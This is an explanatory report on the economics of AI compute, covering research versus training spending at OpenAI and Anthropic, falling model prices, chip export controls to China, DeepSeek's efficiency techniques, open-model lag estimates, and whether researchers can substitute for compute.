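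The table also lists dollars rather than operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because programs crash and machines wait between runs. If final runs achieved 35 percent utilisation and everything else 15 percent, OpenAI's final runs would have accounted for about 20 percent of the operations but 9.6 percent of the spending.

The remaining 90 percent includes the cost of any large model that OpenAI trained in full but decided not to release, as well as the cost of trying out ideas. Even so, most of the money clearly went to finding out what to train. With half the budget, OpenAI could still have afforded the same final runs, but it would have had to cut everything else by more than half. A competitor that learned from OpenAI's results could skip many of the experiments, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs.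 Their prediction holds for MiniMax but not for Z.ai.

### Where the ratio of one to three comes from

Some studies assume that developers spend one dollar on research computing for every three on training. The ratio probably comes from the same press reports that Epoch AI used. According to these reports, OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research "amortized over multiple years".

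Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts, so the $1 billion may be only part of what OpenAI spent on research computing that year. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. The $3 billion for "training" is also much more than the final runs could have cost, so most of it must have paid for other things, such as trial runs and models that OpenAI released later or never released.

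If everything except the final runs of released models counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on research for every dollar on final runs. This ratio is 27 times the one-to-three ratio, almost entirely because people define "training" differently. The assumption about amortisation matters much less. Final runs took 12 percent of the total if the $1 billion was the full cost of research computing, and about 7 percent if OpenAI spread the cost over four years.

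Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated training costs from research costs. The documents date from September 2024 and include forecasts for the rest of that year. They are good enough to show that final runs were a small part of the spending, but the $1 billion figure alone does not establish how much compute went to experiments.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). These are outside estimates, and the exact amounts are uncertain.

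Epoch AI attributes the fall to better post-training. Most developers had spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on everything after it. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training. If a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, tripling the pre-training adds $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling the post-training. If the new techniques cut the pre-training needed about tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates, that model's performance would cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

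OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and produced a better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked enough time, experiment compute or suitable training data. The techniques still needed many trials, and each trial takes longer and costs more on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were already better at programming.

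The better method saved money on the final training run but did not reduce the cost of research. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024, and developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. A company with the same idea but a tenth of the budget for experiments might not have got it to work by August 2025.

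At other companies, too, a larger final run didn't guarantee a better model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, but most of the best models were trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat its rivals.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers can scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it catches up in eight months, and tripling it then doubles the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

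### Lower prices and higher bills

Getting a given result from a finished model now costs users much less than before. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models through three tests by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. They excluded any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025.

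The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on problems in the style of AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but this estimate comes from only 13 observations, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the price didn't fall.

To estimate how much of this came from better methods, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices gives the contribution of better methods and data.

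| Reason for the fall in price | Science questions, per year | Competition mathematics, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods and data | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| The rest, probably competition between sellers | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| All together | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The threefold gain applies only to the models that offered the best value. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given score on the science questions fell 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

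Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This bill can rise even as the price of computing falls, because better answers take more calculation. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the bill rises tenfold. On the science questions, the best-value models improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant. Holding it constant made much less difference on the other two tests.

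Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices across the whole market. The usual kind of price index follows each product from month to month. For AI models it fell only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They bring out a more capable one at a similar price instead. To capture this, Zhu fitted a formula to the listed prices:

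$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

Here *p* is the price per token, $\theta$ is the model's capability estimated from test scores, and $\delta_t$ is a number for each month. The monthly change in $\delta_t$ is the change in price at constant capability. On this measure, prices fell about 40 percent a year, with an interval of 10 to 59 percent.

A 40 percent fall is a 1.7-fold drop, compared with the 5- to 10-fold drop that Gundlach and colleagues found. The difference is partly because Zhu averaged over all listed models rather than only those with the best value. But even the lowest price among models of above-median capability fell only 1.6-fold a year in Zhu's data. Gundlach and colleagues also measured the price of reaching specific test scores, and their data end in November 2025, before the period from January to July 2026 when Zhu's index did not fall.

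Customers care more about the price of a completed task than the price of a token, but Zhu could not establish that the price per task had fallen. The only available counts of tokens per task came from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number. After the period covered by Zhu's data, Anthropic said that its new model Opus 5.5 cost about 40 percent less per task than its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

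List prices are also a poor guide to what computing costs the developer. Anthropic spent 88 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving its customers in the first half of 2025, and 15 cents a year later. A developer can keep its prices flat while its costs fall, so the pause in Zhu's index doesn't mean computing stopped getting cheaper.

### What a fixed budget buys in mathematics

A mathematics test shows how the cost of success differs from the cost of searching for it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. An AI model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a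 computer check every step.

Epoch AI tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the whole run cost about $20,000. The other four models had the same allowance and solved none, so at this budget a better model mattered more than the money. The test doesn't show how much of Astra's advantage came from better methods and how much from more training compute.

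Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three nearly $70,000 each.

The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost between $47 and $617 each and about $1,600 together, less than 1 percent of the total. Almost all the rest paid for failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. Somebody who knew in advance which attempts would succeed could have had the same five solutions for about $1,600. OpenAI's research spending looks similar, because the company can't know which experiments will be useful until it has paid for them.

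The larger budget probably helped solve the three additional problems, since every solution cost more than the original limit of $300. But Epoch AI also changed the set-up and tried many problems several times, which may also have helped. Writing proofs in Lean adds to the cost. One earlier proof by an OpenAI model was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines long in Lean.

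Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by October 29, 2026. OpenAI solved many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs. Without knowing how much those proofs cost, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had a better method or simply spent more.

### Shortages and planned spending

Developers sometimes have the money for more computing and still can't get it. Anthropic wrote in its October 2026 prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so its immediate problem was a lack of machines.

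Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer that buys this far ahead and underestimates demand runs short no matter how much it earns in the meantime, though it can rent more at short notice for a higher price per unit. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim, argues that this caution was a mistake.

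It is harder to tell how much research Anthropic gave up, because the company treats its computing as one pool and does not disclose how it allocates it among training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate the split.

| Anthropic's computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
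| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

At Anthropic, the share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds. The company seems to have given its own work a growing share of its machines while customers wanted more than it could supply. Some of the internal use is employees running Claude for ordinary tasks, so the research share is smaller than two thirds. For OpenAI, the best evidence that scarce computing held back research is Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, which is an inference from outside the company.

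The shortage extended beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Chips were becoming more efficient, but use was growing faster. More money could not have increased the supply immediately, because manufacturers could make only so many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the 2025 limit to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit), not to the processors themselves.

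Developers can also slow down by choice. Anthropic has called for the industry to pace its progress for safety, although Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A pause for safety would leave a developer with unused computing, so it should not count as evidence of a shortage.

The largest cloud companies invested $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. On that trend, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These sums overlap because developers rent many of the machines that cloud companies buy.

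Anthropic's prospectus leaves the total for computing blank, and outside estimates differ. Forlini (2026) reports that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to have its own data centres. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the prospectus and got $782 billion to $807 billion over the years to 2036. Some of these amounts are maximums, and Anthropic can cancel its largest contract for Nvidia chips, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

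A single developer's computing can for now grow faster than the world's supply, because most AI computing goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's estimates. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Once the leading developers use most of the available machines, they can keep growing at their present rate only if the industry builds new ones faster. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks building faster would require dramatic economic changes.

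Money may become the tighter limit before then. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Revenue in that quarter was nearly fifteen times as high as a year earlier, while computing costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic can pay for the machines it has ordered if revenue keeps growing much faster than costs. Otherwise, it will have to cancel contracts where it can, raise more money, or spend less on experiments.

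## What researchers with less computing have achieved

Some research groups have far less computing than the leading American companies. If their shortage is unrelated to the quality of their ideas, their results provide a natural experiment in how far good methods can make up for hardware. Chinese laboratories are the main example, because the US government has restricted their access to advanced chips since 2022. University researchers are another example.

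The methods of a laboratory with less computing can look better than they are if it also trains on answers from a richer rival's model, rents American chips in other countries, buys smuggled ones, reads published methods or hires the rival's staff. Export controls explain only part of the difference in computing, because Chinese companies also have less money. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

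### Export controls and chip sales

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's best training chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, and a year later the US government banned that too. Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to controls on chipmaking equipment, which make mass production more expensive, and to unreliable, poorly documented software.

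US officials eased the policy in January 2026, when they began to consider sales of the H200, a stronger version of the H100, case by case. A seller's exports to China and Macau could not exceed half its shipments to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. By May 11, officials had approved about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, roughly a quarter of the number requested, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*.

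Few of these chips reached the mainland. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

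By then the Chinese government was also keeping chips out, to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

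The United States also tightened the rules on renting computing power. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) describes a new ban on advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, but HeadTopics describes a licence requirement for larger amounts of computing. Officials had already refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Enforcement is imperfect. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* repeats a New York Times report that one approved buyer's address was an empty building.

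Whether the American or the Chinese government causes the shortage matters little for the natural experiment, because neither bases its decision on how good a laboratory's ideas are. A bigger problem is that outsiders can only estimate each laboratory's disadvantage, because they don't know how many chips it uses at home and abroad.

### How DeepSeek saved computing

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of an investment fund, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model. It had built R1 on V3, a language model it had released a month earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips.

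DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained on about the same amount of text and released the same year, uses all of its 405 billion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the Meta model took about eleven times as much. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most tests. Almost all of the elevenfold difference comes from V3's use of fewer parameters per token. Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts language models years earlier, and DeepSeek made the idea work very well at this size.

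The H800's slow links made that harder, because the sub-networks of such a model sit on different chips that have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the calculation so that chips exchanged data while they computed, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this traffic. They also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles the speed of a multiplication but adds rounding errors. They limited these errors by rescaling small blocks of numbers separately, and in tests the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

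Another method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A standard Transformer with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers for each earlier token in each layer. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress these into 576, a 57-fold reduction. Llama 3.1 405B already used a simpler method that stores 2,048, so the saving over contemporary practice was closer to fourfold. The saving matters most when a model serves many users or writes long answers.

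For reasoning, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, which it had introduced in 2024 in work on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In reinforcement learning, developers often train a second large network to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. DeepSeek instead had the model answer each question several times and compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

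$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The group average replaces the second network, which saves memory and computation.

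### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. News reports often presented this figure for V3 as the cost of R1, or even of the company's whole effort.

According to the technical report, the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. DeepSeek has not published its total spending on computing for V3. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 10 to 23 percent of spending on research computing. If the same was true of V3, the full computing bill was roughly $25 million to $58 million.

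V3 was still cheap to train. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated, but estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek's later models have also been cheap to use. A long test run at list prices cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, although list prices include very different profit margins. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

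The heads of Chinese laboratories still describe access to chips as a constraint, even with methods that need less computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that weaker model designs and training doubled the computing that Chinese laboratories needed compared with the best foreign ones, and that learning less from their data doubled it again.

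At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had far more computing power and put much of it into next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai thought the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. People who want more chips have a reason to complain of shortages, though they also have a reason to impress investors and customers.

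### How far behind they are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI.

Most other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because Chinese companies make most of the best open models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule favors open models, because uncertain scores make a significant difference harder to find. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

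In July 2026, AISI compared models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models of four months earlier. On a 32-step attack, it matched a leading model from nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it did worse than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that had not been the best of its time. AISI's overall range of four to seven months therefore understates how far behind DeepSeek was on the 32-step attack.

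The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer delay of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public set of science questions (90 percent to 91) but scored well below it on an unpublished test of translating programs into other languages (44 percent to 60). Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 about equal to a six-month-old OpenAI model.

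*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index of published test results, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a cybersecurity comparison from October.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open model, many tests | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model, many tests | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 months |
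| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, one index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The shortest lags come from public tests, which developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people running them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve open models badly. The lag may also be longer than tests show because leading companies don't release all their best models.

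How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with the leading American models depends on the test. It beat them at programming the visible parts of websites, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind at cyberattacks. On the same 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When it had to exploit 41 flaws in a web browser, it never gained full control of the browser, while the best models did so about 20 times.

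### Better methods or copied ones

A lag of a few months looks small for laboratories with roughly a tenth of the computing. One way to judge it is to compare it with how far behind they would be using the leaders' methods with less computing.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's training compute rose about threefold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 1.6-fold a year. If methods and data improved tenfold a year, as Ho has loosely guessed, effective compute at the frontier grew about 16-fold a year. A laboratory eight months behind would then have 1/16^(8/12), or about a sixth, of the leaders' effective compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. To be only eight months behind, Moonshot would have to get 1.8 times as much from each operation as the leaders did. The table repeats the calculation for a shorter lag and for slower improvement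 in methods.

| Yearly improvement in methods at the frontier | Extra efficiency if the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.7× | 4.0× |
| 10× | 4.5× | 1.8× |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI's newer models may have used more compute. Still, the followers seem to get several times as much capability from each operation in the final training run as the leaders.

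Comparisons of individual models suggest the same. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated R1 that equalled Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. It came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used an eighth of the training compute. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba and OpenAI released open models trained with almost exactly the same amount of compute, and Alibaba's scored higher, 145.8 to 140.8. The margins of error overlap, and OpenAI may not put its best methods into a model that anyone can examine, but the result gives no sign that Alibaba's methods were worse.

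People who believe that better methods can make up for a lack of hardware attribute this to scarcity. Epoch AI agrees that a shortage of computing pushes laboratories to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A company with much larger training runs loses more if such an idea fails, so it may prefer a proven method.

An opposing view is that laboratories with less computing are efficient because they build on discoveries that others paid for. OpenAI and Google, which both have abundant computing, developed the modern Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and reasoning models. Other laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months of o1. Rivals can learn from a published result that something is possible and roughly what to try, even if it gives no details.

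Training on a rival's answers is a more direct form of copying. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI converts to about 100 billion tokens. Far less can be enough. In its own experiments, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of output from its own model R1 to teach reasoning to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent.

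Training a model on a larger model's answers, known as distillation, can raise its test scores without giving it all of the larger model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on the hardest cybersecurity tasks than on programming. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this explanation, and a lack of training on such tasks would also explain the gap.

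DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence that researchers with less computing have not simply copied the leading labs. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps from users, so rivals could not easily train on them. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek therefore had to find a working method itself, though it knew from o1 that one existed.

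Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold shortage of computing severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. It doubts that original ideas favour the poorer laboratories, because testing ideas also takes computing and the richer ones can hire the best-paid researchers. Richer and poorer laboratories can also copy each other's published methods. This assessment fits both the extra efficiency in the table and the fact that no Chinese model has yet led Epoch AI's index. The record doesn't show how much of the extra efficiency comes from a follower's own ideas. To find out, researchers would need a laboratory that was short of computing and had no access to stronger models.

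### What university researchers can train

Universities have much less computing than Chinese companies. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Respondents typically had between one and eight graphics processors for days or weeks at a time, and only about a tenth had access to the H100, then the standard chip in industry.

Training Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 processors three days, or 192 processor-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four newer processors, with better use of memory and faster code, could repeat the training in 18 days, or 72 processor-days. Students could therefore study how a billion-parameter model learns. But training Pythia-1B took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and training GPT-5 probably took more than 30,000 times as much.

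As training runs grew, universities dropped out of the largest ones. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that all-academic teams produced about 65 percent of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent a decade later. Stanford's *AI Index Report* attributes nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024 to industry, and more than 90 percent in 2025. Universities also lost researchers to companies in these years, so computing may not be the only cause.

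A small team can sometimes come close to a famous result. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs, but the company at first published only an outline of the method. Within seven months, academics had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a common measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute. Like R1, RoseTTAFold shows how quickly people can follow once they know that something works.

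Academics and other researchers with small budgets have also originated methods that the largest companies adopted.

| Method | Origin | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014) | University of Montreal | Lets a translation program refer back to any word of the original sentence; the Transformer is built on it |
| Latent diffusion (2021) | Universities in Munich and Heidelberg | Generates images in a compressed form, which takes much less calculation |
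| FlashAttention (2022) | Stanford University | Moves fewer numbers in and out of a chip's memory |
| Direct preference optimisation (2023) | Stanford University | Trains a model on people's choices between answers without a separate network to score them |
| Muon (2024) | Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, and collaborators | Trains small language models faster than AdamW |

All five were small enough to test on a few chips, and researchers invented several of them to save computing. They are also famous successes, so we can't use them to estimate what share of good ideas can be found on a small budget.

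Other people usually had to use much more computing before these methods mattered. The inventors of latent diffusion trained their models on single chips, but Stable Diffusion, the image generator that made the method popular, took about 150,000 chip-hours. Jordan developed Muon on models about the size of GPT-2. When Moonshot used it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, some numbers inside the network grew dangerously large, and Moonshot's engineers had to add a correction.

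### Who gains most from better algorithms

If better algorithms help well-equipped developers most, those developers' lead in capability should grow even when their advantage in computing stays the same. There are good reasons to expect this, since some algorithmic savings grow with compute and only large companies can test ideas at full scale.

The Chinese record gives this prediction little support so far. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing has not changed much. The average lead of closed models over open ones on its index went from about 7 points in 2023–2025 to 8 points in early 2026, a change well within the margin of error. AISI found that the lag shrank, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months later. There is no lasting trend over a longer period either. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models took more than a year to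 match GPT-4, while R1 appeared only four months after the first version of o1.

The prediction could still be right about the algorithms themselves. Followers quickly learn about new methods and can train on answers from the leaders' models, and both would hide an advantage the leaders would otherwise have. That help would shrink if leading companies published less or kept their strongest models private. Leaders can also run more copies of those models to speed up their research, which Epoch AI expects to matter more over the next few years.

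The record of universities fits the prediction better. The methods behind most large models were public, and academics developed some of those methods, yet the share of large models built by academics fell. More efficient training let a student with four processors train a billion-parameter model, but companies used the same improvements, on far more processors, to build models that no university could afford to train.

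## Whether research effort can make up for scarce computing

Chinese laboratories and universities have achieved a lot with little computing, but they could also learn from richer rivals, so their results don't show how far extra research effort can replace machines. Economists study this by treating research as production, with computing and labour as the inputs and better methods as the output. They may then be able to estimate how easily one input can replace the other from how companies change their purchases when prices change.

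### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can take the place of another. In the formula economists usually use, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, $\gamma$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and *F* is the research effort that the two inputs produce together:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

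Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a laboratory starts with one unit of each, giving a research effort of 1. It then hires more researchers but buys no more computers.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, is below 1, the two are complements. Extra researchers help at first, but they soon spend their time waiting for machines, and the available computing limits total research effort however many are hired. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing.

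Researchers can estimate $\sigma$ from how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per employee by a factor of $2^{\sigma}$. This is a fourfold increase if $\sigma$ is 2, but only a 1.4-fold increase if it is 0.5.

### Two answers from the same four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

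Whitfill and Wu saw a possible flaw in this calculation. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so a given amount of compute pays for fewer useful experiments. In an alternative model they therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

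Here $K_{\text{training}}$ is the compute that the company uses to train its models, and *x* is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be while still teaching researchers what they need. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are enough, *x* is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

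The same history can support either answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of its earlier level while wages stay the same. A company responds by using 400 times as much research compute per employee, and its training runs also grow 400-fold. An economist who counts raw compute sees a tenfold change in relative prices and a 400-fold change in the ratio of compute to labour, which gives a $\sigma$ of 2.6. Another economist counts near-frontier experiments. Each experiment now takes 400 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. By this measure $\sigma$ is zero, because the 40-fold price rise hasn't led the company to replace any experiments with labour.

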